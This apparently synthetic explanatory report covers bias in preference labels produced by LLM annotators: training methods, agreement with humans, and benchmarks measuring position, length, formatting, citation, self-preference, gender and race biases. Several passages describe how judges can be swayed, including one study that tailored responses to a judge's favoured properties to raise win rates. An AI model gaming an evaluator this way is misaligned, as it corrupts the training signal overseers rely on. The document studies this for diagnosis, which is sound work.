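# Societal Bias in Preference Data Labelled by Language Models

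## What is preference data, and what would make it socially biased?

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. Developers use this data late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to steer the model towards answers that people want. In the standard method, human annotators supply the labels, but many developers now prompt another large language model (LLM) to do it. Such a model is called an LLM annotator or, in much of the literature, an "LLM judge". If its labels systematically favour or disfavour a social group, that bias enters the data from which other models learn.

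### From a prompt to a trained model

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example from its dataset of the same name. A user asks when it is generally considered best to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct answers in two sentences, recommending morning or afternoon and advising the user to consult a professional about the dose. LLaMA2-70B-Chat gives a numbered list covering the time of day, sun exposure, meals with fat and a regular routine. The annotator, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored the short answer 3 out of 5 for following the instruction and the long one 5, citing the short one's lack of detail. On that criterion, the two answers form a preference pair, with the list as the "chosen" response and the two sentences as the "rejected" one. The reason for the choice can't be determined from the label alone, because an annotator that simply preferred long answers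 would have produced the same label.

To produce such pairs in bulk, developers collect prompts from real users or existing datasets and have one or more models write candidate responses. The annotator then either compares the candidates directly and picks the better one, or scores every response so that the developer can pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for the direct method, with instructions to "act as an impartial judge", to compare responses A and B on points such as completeness, factual accuracy, safety and style, and to avoid position bias (favouring an answer for its place in the order) and length bias (favouring an answer for its length).

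Training on the pairs needs some link between labels and quality. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write it in this form:

P(Y₁ preferred to Y₂ | X) = σ(r(X, Y₁) − r(X, Y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here X is the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ are the responses, and r is a hidden quality score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

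The model assumes that an annotator has a single score for each response to a given prompt, and that the choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores and on chance. The order in which the responses appear should therefore make no difference. The model also treats a group of annotators as one person. Suppose that half of them choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 55%. Under the model, this rate implies that the two responses are nearly equal in quality, although neither half of the group sees them that way.

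Developers then use the preference data in one of two ways. In the older method, they train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When the labels come from a language model instead of people, this method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

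Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. The language model that best solves the penalised problem satisfies

r(X, Y) = β log [π(Y | X) / π_ref(Y | X)] + a term that depends on the prompt alone,

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a formula in the language model's own probabilities, which developers can fit to the labels directly. In effect DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Xia and colleagues note a weakness: when preferences are nearly deterministic, the method can overfit the labels and neglect the penalty. An annotator that returns the same verdict on every repetition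 would supply data of that sort.

Neither route separates the good reasons for a label from the bad ones, so the model can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on pairs that the developers had ordered by another rule.

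### How UltraFeedback replaced the human annotator

UltraFeedback (2023) set the pattern for much later work. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, randomly chose four models from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. They included both strong and weak models from the same families so that a family's writing style would not be mistaken for quality.

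GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A single prompt contained all four responses and a description of what each score meant, and required a rationale for every score. Comparing the scores yielded 340,025 pairs, more than twice as many as in any other open preference dataset the team listed.

These measures are meant to reduce ambiguity and inconsistency, so they would not remove a bias that GPT-4 applied consistently. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed GPT-4 could imitate human annotators and evaluate fairly. In their check, it agreed with the majority of three student annotators on 68.6% of comparisons. They also write that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". They were describing preference data in general, with human annotators as the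 default, but the point applies more strongly to a dataset labelled entirely by one model.

### Who labels preference data now

The large open preference datasets rely on LLM annotators. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in scientific writing, examined four open datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in the study's version of UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture on the same four criteria. The two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, had 7,000 and 22,000 pairs.

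Technical reports from 2026 show that developers still use the UltraFeedback recipe, with newer models in each role. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes 245,898 pairs of responses. The developers took prompts from an existing dataset, discarded its responses and labels, and generated new responses with a pool of 24 models. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, scored each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria. The developers averaged the four scores and paired the best response with the worst.

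The developers trained only the larger of the two Apertus models on this fixed dataset, but they trained both with online DPO, a variant that builds its pairs during training. The model wrote new responses to each prompt, a smaller annotator scored them for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The developers justified using one criterion by noting that the four scores were highly correlated. The scores may correlate because good responses are good in every respect, or because the annotator's four scores all reflect one overall judgement of the response.

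The Japanese LLM-jp project used a similar method with a single source of responses. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model in training wrote four responses per prompt, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers kept a pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which guards against length bias. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Because gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the answers that the models earlier learned to imitate, its habits entered the training through both the example answers and the scores.

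Other developers form pairs without an LLM annotator. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs in which the chosen text always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected text from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so no human or model compares the two. That dataset comes from the Allen Institute for AI, whose own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes later using a language model to score open-ended chat during reinforcement learning. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers scored responses to writing tasks with a reward model they had trained themselves.

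LLM labels are well documented in open pipelines, but much less is public about commercial models. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) observes that most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Anthropic is a partial exception. In January 2026 it wrote that Claude uses the company's constitution to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", but it gave no numbers and did not say how much human labelling remains.

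Cost is the most obvious reason for the change. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test set for LLM judges, trained annotators took an average of 12 minutes per example, at $25 an hour. At that rate, labelling a dataset as large as the one described in *Apertus 1.5* would take about 49,000 hours and cost roughly $1.2 million. Simple labelling would cost less, since these annotators also checked facts and wrote out their reasons.

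Speed matters as much when labelling happens during training. In the online DPO run for the smaller Apertus model, the annotator had to score 12 responses to each of about 243,000 prompts in less than 12 hours. That is about 2.9 million responses, more than any human workforce could score in that time.

Developers can also give an LLM annotator written principles to apply to every response. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model, describes how Qwen3-32B scored answers on controversial issues by how well they followed a written charter, which was included in full in the prompt. This makes the intended standard public, unlike the unstated preferences of a crowd, but the annotator may still apply it unevenly.

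### Noise, error and bias

A label can be wrong without being biased. Some errors are random, as when an annotator sees the same pair twice and gives different answers. Random errors don't consistently favour one kind of response, so over many pairs they largely cancel out.

For the rest, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, offer a useful formulation. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of responses R and a context C, meaning everything else in the prompt. Ideally its verdict depends only on Q, how well each response does the task:

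J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)})

In practice the verdict may also depend on Z, attributes of a response that are irrelevant to the task, and on the context:

J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)}, {Zᵢ}, C)

If a judge overlooks an arithmetic error and so prefers a response that gives the square root of 36 as 7, it has misjudged Q. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error. They call it judgment bias when a change in Z or C systematically shifts the verdict while Q stays the same, for example when an invented reference to an authority leads the judge to prefer a wrong answer.

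The distinction between error and bias is less clear when the errors involve social groups. An annotator who poorly understands a dialect or a country's customs will misjudge responses that depend on them. Each mistake comes from a lack of knowledge, but the resulting labels err in the same direction about the same group, so training on them has the same effect as training on biased labels.

Xia and colleagues instead call an annotator biased whenever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. This is easy to measure if human labels exist, but an annotator that faithfully copied a human prejudice would count as unbiased. Societal bias has to be judged against the quality of the response, and agreement with people is only indirect evidence of that quality.

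Agreement between models has the same limit. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derived its pairs from gpt-oss-120b's annotations, then had three other models annotate the same 2,400 responses. Only 1.2% of the pairs reversed direction. This is evidence against noise and against quirks of one annotator, but a bias that all four models share would not raise that figure. Djuhera and colleagues found more disagreement when they checked five open datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of them, including UltraFeedback and the human-labelled HelpSteer. Some of that gap is noise and some may be the reward model's own mistakes, so the gap does not measure bias.

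Bias and noise in preference labels affect training differently. Noise only slows learning, but *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of models that moderate group discussions, warns that optimizing against a judge whose judgments don't match people's "installs the judge's biases as explicit policy".

### Three forms of societal bias

Labels have a societal bias when they systematically depend on a social group, its language or its opinions rather than on the quality of the response. The simplest form is a reaction to identity cues, which are anything in the prompt or response that signals a group, such as a name or a statement like "as a woman". If a response about vitamin D is no longer preferred once its writer mentions being a woman, and the content is otherwise the same, the label has responded to the cue and should not have changed. But some cues are relevant to the task. A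 user's pregnancy, for instance, changes what good advice about supplements contains. Two of the 12 types of bias that Zhou and colleagues test, gender and race, take this form.

Labels can also penalise the way a group writes, even when nobody states an identity. Two responses may carry the same information, one in standard English and the other in African American English or the English of a second-language speaker, and the labels may regularly favour the standard version. Whether they should depends on the request. A prompt that asks for a formal letter makes register part of the task, while a casual question about supplements does not. An auditor has to decide which case applies before counting how often the non-standard version loses.

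Bias is harder to define when the responses express opinions. Suppose a prompt asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, and two accurate, well-written responses lean in opposite directions. Annotators from different political or cultural groups will choose differently, even if none of them has misread anything. In the notation above, the groups disagree about Q itself, so there is no fixed quality to compare the labels with. A researcher can measure whose choices the labels match best, but calling the result a bias also requires a premise about whose choices they should match. The possible standards conflict, because labels that follow the majority of a population will fit its minorities less well, and fitting all groups equally may require departing from the majority.

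*Apertus* addresses this with a public survey in which respondents said how far chatbots should follow each of its principles. Such a survey can show support for a principle, but the annotator still has to decide which of two answers about immigration follows that principle better.

### Reward models and LLM annotators

Much of the research on bias in preference learning tests reward models, which differ from LLM annotators. An LLM annotator is a general language model that gets its criteria from a prompt, so a developer can change them by rewriting the prompt. It is usually shown several responses together and can give reasons for its judgments. A typical reward model has learned its criteria from preference pairs and gives a numerical score to one response at a time.

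Some systems fall in between. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained on preference pairs and reasons in text before estimating the chance that a response beats a fixed reference answer. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, an older reward model that reads both responses at once. On one dataset, it picked the human-preferred response 72.0% of the time when that response came first and 38.8% of the time when it came second. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot be affected by the order of the responses, so how a system receives its input can matter more than what it is called.

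Evidence about an annotator's bias is also evidence about a reward model trained on its labels, as in the legal example above, because the reward model learns to predict any consistent tilt in those labels. A bias in the reward model is weaker evidence about the annotator, because the reward model can also acquire a bias from its base model or from other data. Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on 749,702 pairs, of which 340,025 had labels from GPT-4 and the rest relied on human judgements. Tracing a bias in that model to GPT-4 would require further tests.

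The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, so the label cannot show which difference decided it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* therefore used open reward models to score minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in a single feature. Such a result holds only for the reward models tested. It gives reason to suspect the same bias in an LLM annotator, particularly one built on the same base model, but only a test of that annotator can confirm it. When the annotator is itself a reward model, as in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, it can be tested this way directly.

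## How reliable are preference labels from language models?

Developers usually check an LLM annotator by asking people to label a sample of the same pairs and counting how often the labels match. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. A model that agrees with people 65% of the time is a poor substitute for a human annotator if people agree with each other 90% of the time, but it does about as well as another person would if they agree only 60% of the time.

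### Agreement with people

To check UltraFeedback's labels, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses. The students could choose either response or declare a tie, so random answers would match a third of the time. GPT-4's labels matched a single student's on 59.7% of pairs on average, about as often as any two students' labels matched each other (55–58%).

The figure for the majority is higher mainly because a majority vote removes some individual errors. Suppose four annotators choose between two options, make independent mistakes, and each label 80% of pairs correctly. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, but each agrees with the majority of the other three on 74%. For this reason, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against comparing a model's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals.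 In a fairer comparison, also from Cui and colleagues, each student matched the majority of the other three judges, including GPT-4, on 60–63% of pairs, which still leaves GPT-4 at least five points ahead.

Newer models show a similar pattern on open-ended questions. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked people and models to compare research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as a person 63.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 65.0% of the time, while two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie, and the models chose the opposite side from a person in 10.0% and 7.3% of cases, respectively. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked 288 participants which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, and an LLM matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. In 84.1% of comparisons, an LLM that replaced one person matched the remaining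 people at least as often as that person had.

Agreement can be higher in specialised tasks. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an LLM matched the human consensus on 84% of 500 comparisons of legal reasoning. But agreement also depends on the model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0%.

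Raw percentages can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.27, although their raw agreement was almost equal. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so more of Gemini's agreement came from choosing the more common answer. With 100 samples, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

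Language models don't always agree with people as much as people agree with each other. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), models judged proposed interface improvements. Kappa with the human majority was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between human experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which used yes-or-no labels on whether a response broke a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.1%, compared with 88.9% between people. Newer models don't always agree with people more than older ones do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with a human baseline of 0.80 on 1,994 items, and half of them reached its top tier. In that tier, the open model Llama 3 70B scored 0.811 and the newer GPT-4.5 scored 0.806.

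A model may disagree with a person because the text is ambiguous, not because the model is wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs, three human coders and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. Except for one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Disagreements were concentrated in texts that also divided the coders, and clearer rules reduced them. The study tested classification, not preference labelling, and the coders were the paper's three authors, all doctoral students at Harvard. Still, ambiguity probably also explains part of the low agreement on open-ended preferences, and a better annotator could not remove that part.

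Other labels are wrong. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback. The prompt asked who sings "Jim Dandy to the rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requested a short answer. One response correctly named LaVern Baker and received 2.75 out of 5, while responses naming Cher and "Mr. Featherstone" received 3.25 and 3.0. Lee and colleagues found the error by measuring how similar each response was to a reference answer, which GPT-4o wrote for most of their experiments, and looking for prompts where the scores did not match the similarity. This method can expose isolated mistakes, but it would miss a bias that also shaped the reference answer.

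### What overall agreement hides

An annotator can have a strong societal bias and still agree closely with the correct labels if few pairs trigger the bias. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 pairs, that in 2,000 of them only one response contains an identity cue, and that the annotator always rejects that response. Even if all 2,000 labels are wrong, agreement with the correct labels falls by only two percentage points. If the response with the cue is actually worse in half of those pairs, agreement falls by one point.

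A check the size of UltraFeedback's would miss this. About eight of 400 randomly chosen pairs would contain the cue, and a figure such as 68.6% would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points.

Random errors on the same pairs would lower agreement just as much but do far less harm. An annotator that chose at random on the 2,000 pairs would also be right half the time, so agreement would again fall by one point. But it would reject the response with the cue about 1,000 times, usually between 955 and 1,045, and a model trained on those labels would learn almost nothing about the cue. The biased annotator rejects the response with the cue all 2,000 times, which gives the model a completely consistent pattern to learn.

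Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on a model they had trained with UltraFeedback. Across three benchmarks, GPT-4 gave the model an average win rate of 67.3% and people gave it 64.3%. On the UltraChat prompts, however, GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and people gave it 68.1%. Each benchmark contributed at most 100 pairs, so these gaps are imprecise.

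The direction of the disagreements is therefore worth checking separately. In the drug discovery evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human majority differed on the completeness of seven answers out of 30, and Gemini was stricter every time. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 1 in 64. In the interface study, GPT-5.4 was instead too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%.

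Language models can also give the same labels as people for different reasons. According to *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88–89% of ethical judgments, about as often as people matched each other. But the models and the people based those judgments on different moral grounds, so their labels could differ on new cases where those grounds conflict.

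An annotator's inconsistency can be systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested seven open models by repeatedly asking them to compare city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Some choices formed cycles, in which a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. A single quality score with added noise could not explain these cycles, even after the researchers controlled for wording and order. A mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better than the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging answers to a repeated question reduces random noise, but it would only blend such rankings together.

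*Under the Surface* (2024) tested how easily other models learn these patterns by training small classifiers on human or LLM preferences from two datasets. Classifiers trained on LLM labels were 15 and 11 percentage points less accurate at predicting human labels than those trained on human labels. On one dataset, LLM labels were also much easier to learn, with 66% accuracy against 49% for human labels. On the other, human labels were slightly easier to learn, so LLM labels are not always more regular.

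### How researchers test for bias

Agreement figures can't isolate a bias, so researchers change one feature of a pair and check whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CALM, a set of such tests covering 12 types of bias, and applied it to six models from 2023 and 2024. For some tests, GPT-4o rewrote a response, for example by lengthening it without adding content. For others, the researchers changed the instructions or the order of the responses.

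CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Some verdicts also change when the same model receives the same prompt twice, so Ye and colleagues measured how often models repeat their verdicts on unchanged prompts as a baseline. The models repeated 86–93% of their verdicts on pairs from preference datasets and 97–100% on factual questions. A robustness rate is evidence of bias only if it falls below this baseline. ChatGPT repeated 90.6% of its verdicts when given the same preference pairs again, but only 56.6% when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

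The robustness rate does not depend on which verdict was right, so a judge that corrects a mistake after the change is scored as less robust, just like one that makes a new mistake. Zhou and colleagues designed JudgeBiasBench to avoid this problem. For each of 12 biases, they sampled 500 pairs from the human-labelled HelpSteer3 and treated its labels as the correct answers. Except in the length test, they excluded pairs with large differences in length.

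To test for a stylistic bias, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the feature from the better response and add it to the worse one, changing the content as little as possible. A judge biased towards the feature would then switch to the worse response. To remove pairs whose actual quality had changed, the researchers discarded those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. This probably also removed some pairs in which the added feature had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the remaining 4,504 pairs may understate the biases.

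The benchmark's measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct labels that become wrong after the change:

BSR = (labels that were correct before and wrong after) / (labels that were correct before)

Zhou and colleagues measured how often judges got pairs wrong after first labelling them correctly. A judge that labels 80 pairs correctly and then gets eight of those wrong has a rate of 10%. They tested 11 generative judges, which are language models that write out a verdict, and seven discriminative judges, which are reward models. Overall rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. These rates include the tests for gender and race. The reward models' rates cover only nine of the 12 tests, so they are not fully comparable with those of the generative judges.

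The bias sensitivity rate can overstate bias because it counts harmful changes without subtracting ordinary instability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct labels became wrong but 291 wrong labels became correct, a net loss of 93 labels, or about 2% of all pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 labels became wrong and only 118 became correct. Claude's changes went in both directions, so much of its 10.2% bias sensitivity rate may reflect uncertainty about close pairs, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels clearly shifted towards the added features.

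### Biases that have nothing to do with identity

The table gives the lowest and highest bias sensitivity rates in JudgeBiasBench for three groups of judges. The prompted models are general-purpose LLMs, the usual choice for labelling preference data.

| Change to the pair | Seven prompted models | Four models trained to judge | Seven reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse response made longer | 11.2–66.0% | 23.9–73.8% | 12.5–38.2% |
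| Worse response given more attractive formatting | 12.2–42.2% | 35.9–61.9% | 20.4–50.2% |
| Worse response made more assertive | 5.9–35.3% | 26.3–68.4% | 6.3–28.1% |
| Worse response given a cited authority | 3.1–28.2% | 21.6–62.5% | 3.5–12.4% |
| Prompt states that most people prefer the worse response | 8.8–43.6% | 18.6–40.8% | not tested |
| Worse response moved to first place | 7.9–52.8% | 15.1–31.5% | not tested |

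Position bias is the easiest to test, because only the order of the responses has to change. Zhou and colleagues put the better response first and then swapped the two. Among the prompted models, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can all reason at length before answering, had position bias rates of 8–10%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had a rate of 45.8%.

CALM found position bias in all six models it tested. GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% of its verdicts when the responses were swapped, four points below its baseline, while ChatGPT fell 34 points below its own. When the models chose among three or four responses, most kept fewer than half of their verdicts. Part of that drop is due to chance, since a random choice matches an earlier one half the time with two options but a quarter of the time with four. UltraFeedback's prompt also presented four responses at once, although GPT-4 scored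 them instead of picking one.

The order of the responses still affects current models' verdicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89.0% of its verdicts on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness when the order was reversed. Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 80.3% on those criteria, but only 72–76% on significance and clarity. Some of the changes may be random variation or moves to or from a tie.

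A longer response may be better because it contains more useful information, so a fair test of length bias has to add words without adding value. The two benchmarks differ considerably on the size of this bias. In CALM, lengthening a response moved the models only 2–11 points below their baseline, and some models penalised the padding. In JudgeBiasBench, even o4-mini, which was little affected by position, mislabelled 30.5% of the pairs it had originally labelled correctly.

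Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap between JudgeBiasBench and CALM. JudgeBiasBench uses ordinary preference pairs, and it both shortens the better response and lengthens the worse one. CALM's length test uses factual questions with a clearly better answer. A mild bias toward longer responses can decide the label when two responses are close in quality without reversing it when one is clearly better.

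Ye and colleagues make the same argument more generally because they found larger effects in preference data than on factual questions. Their evidence is weak, since they ran different tests on the two kinds of data. One of the largest effects in CALM came from the factual questions, where adding emotion to a response moved the models 19–34 points below their baseline. The models generally favoured neutral wording, and fear lowered a response's chances of being chosen more than cheerfulness did.

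Almost every judge favoured responses with headings, bold text and lists. This formatting bias was the largest of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12 biases, at 22.1%, and none of the seven reward models had a rate below 20%. The better-formatted response in these comparisons had worse content, though formatting can make an answer easier to use.

**Assertiveness and cited authority.** These tests make a worse answer look more reliable by giving it a confident tone or a reference. Invented references rarely changed the labels of the strongest prompted models, with rates of 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.6% for o4-mini. Models trained to judge did much worse, and more than 60% of Prometheus-7B's correct labels became incorrect in each test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on judging tasks may teach models to rely on superficial features. The judging models in the study are also small, so size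 may account for some of the difference.

CALM compared several kinds of fake citation and found that invented books and quotations influenced the models more than web addresses did. The models often gave the fake citation as a reason for their choice. Scores also shifted when a model was told that an answer had been revised, but the models never gave this as a reason. An annotator's written rationale can therefore reveal some biases and omit others, which limits the value of the rationales that UltraFeedback required for every score.

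**Majority opinion.** Adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe that R2 is better" moved all six CALM models 13–31 points below their baseline. Claude 3.5 fell furthest, although it was the most robust of the six overall. Changing the percentage made little difference. This bias matters less than the others for preference data, because normal labelling prompts don't include information about what most people prefer.

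**A model's own text.** To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate a model's favouritism from the quality of its responses. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten LLMs to answer 500 prompts and then judge the answers in pairs. They compared the win rate each model gave itself with the average it received from the other judges. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, about 90% higher than the 18% it received from the others. GPT-4o gave itself a lower win rate than the others did, 26% against 42%. On the team's own 100 prompts, the range was narrower, from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

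Ye and colleagues used scores instead of pairs, comparing the score each model gave its own responses with the scores other models gave them. Five of the six models scored their own responses 4–9% higher than the other models did, while ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower. This design can't separate self-preference from general leniency, since a model that scores all responses generously would also score its own higher. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs, where a judge must favour one response over the other.

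Self-preference can enter preference data whenever the annotator also wrote some of the responses. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool, so it would have scored its own response on about one prompt in four. It is unclear how much this affected the labels, because self-preference varies widely between models, and some even disfavour their own responses.

### How human and model preferences differed in 2024

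Tests like these can only find a bias that the researchers thought to add. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead used about 5,200 ordinary pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Users had already chosen a response in each pair, and Li and colleagues collected choices from 32 LLMs on the same pairs, presenting the responses in both orders to offset position bias.

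They then listed 29 properties, such as being polite, lengthy or free of severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of these properties for each response, and the researchers recorded a value φ of +1 if response A was better on a property, −1 if B was better and 0 if they were equal. A regression estimated how much weight α each judge gave to each property:

P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

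This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in quality broken down into properties. If two responses differ in only one property, σ(α) is the chance that the response with more of it wins. A value of 50% means the property has no influence.

People were less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. People had a 63% chance of preferring the response with fewer severe errors, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo. For moderate errors, the chances were 52% and 58%, and minor errors hardly affected either's choices. People also disliked responses that stated a model's limits and favoured responses that supported their opinions. GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correcting a user's mistakes and clarifying an unclear request.

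The result on errors may exaggerate GPT-4-Turbo's sensitivity to them, because GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors. If it wrongly identified a mistake in a response, it would probably reject that response too. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had found. The human labels came from website users judging answers to their own questions, often without a way to verify them.

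Li and colleagues also compared the judges' weights. The average correlation was 0.83 among models under 14 billion parameters, 0.88 among models over 30 billion, and 0.74 between the two groups. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. Agreement on a label between two models of similar size is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

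Li and colleagues showed that a judge's known preferences can be exploited. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write responses with the three properties that GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured most. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, this raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the same method raised the win rate to only 51%, but asking for the three properties that this judge favoured least cut it to 22%. These models are now old, so the study is better evidence that human and model preferences can differ systematically than of what current model annotators prefer.

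### Why accuracy does not guarantee resistance to bias

Accuracy on ordinary pairs can't distinguish a judge that assesses content but makes some mistakes from one that picks the right response for the wrong reason, such as its length. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 70% of ordinary pairs. A judge that only counts words will label 70% of them correctly, about as many as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on the original pairs in JudgeBiasBench (69.1%), but it will be wrong on every pair where the worse response is longer.

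Zhou and colleagues found such a difference between two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On the original pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was 83.1% accurate and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was 83.0%. After the changes, the first lost 23.3% of its correct labels and the Skywork model lost 11.4%. A developer could not have told from accuracy on the original pairs that the Skywork model was more robust.

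A bias can raise accuracy on a test that rewards it. In JudgeBiasBench's position test, the better response always came first in the original pairs, and Qwen3-8B labelled 86.4% of them correctly. It labelled only 66.4% of the original pairs correctly in the majority-opinion test, which drew its pairs from the same source. Much of its accuracy in the position test probably came from a tendency to choose the first response, since swapping the order turned almost half of its correct labels into wrong ones.

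## Does a sign of gender or race change the label?

A sign of gender or race can change the label, but how much depends on where the sign appears. In one 2026 study, adding a sentence such as "I am black" to the start of the better response changed up to 55% of a judge's correct labels to wrong ones. In another study from that year, swapping which response was attributed to a "Black" author and which to a "White" author shifted verdicts by at most eight percentage points. Both results could be true of the same judge, because only the first test includes any penalty for the added sentence itself.

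### A statement added to the better response

For the gender and race tests in JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues added a short first-person statement, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the start of the better response and left the worse one unchanged. A judge that penalises the statement may then switch to the worse response. The gender test has 327 pairs and the race test has 297. The table gives the range of bias sensitivity rates for each group of judges, with the median in brackets.

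| Judges | Gender statement | Race statement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven prompted models | 8.9–22.0% (16.3%) | 12.7–29.5% (21.7%) |
| Four models trained to judge | 17.4–27.8% (22.7%) | 19.5–40.4% (27.0%) |
| Seven reward models | 15.2–35.2% (23.2%) | 18.0–55.0% (24.0%) |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate for gender, about 26 of its 293 correct labels. The reward model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 had the highest rate for race, about 137 of 249.

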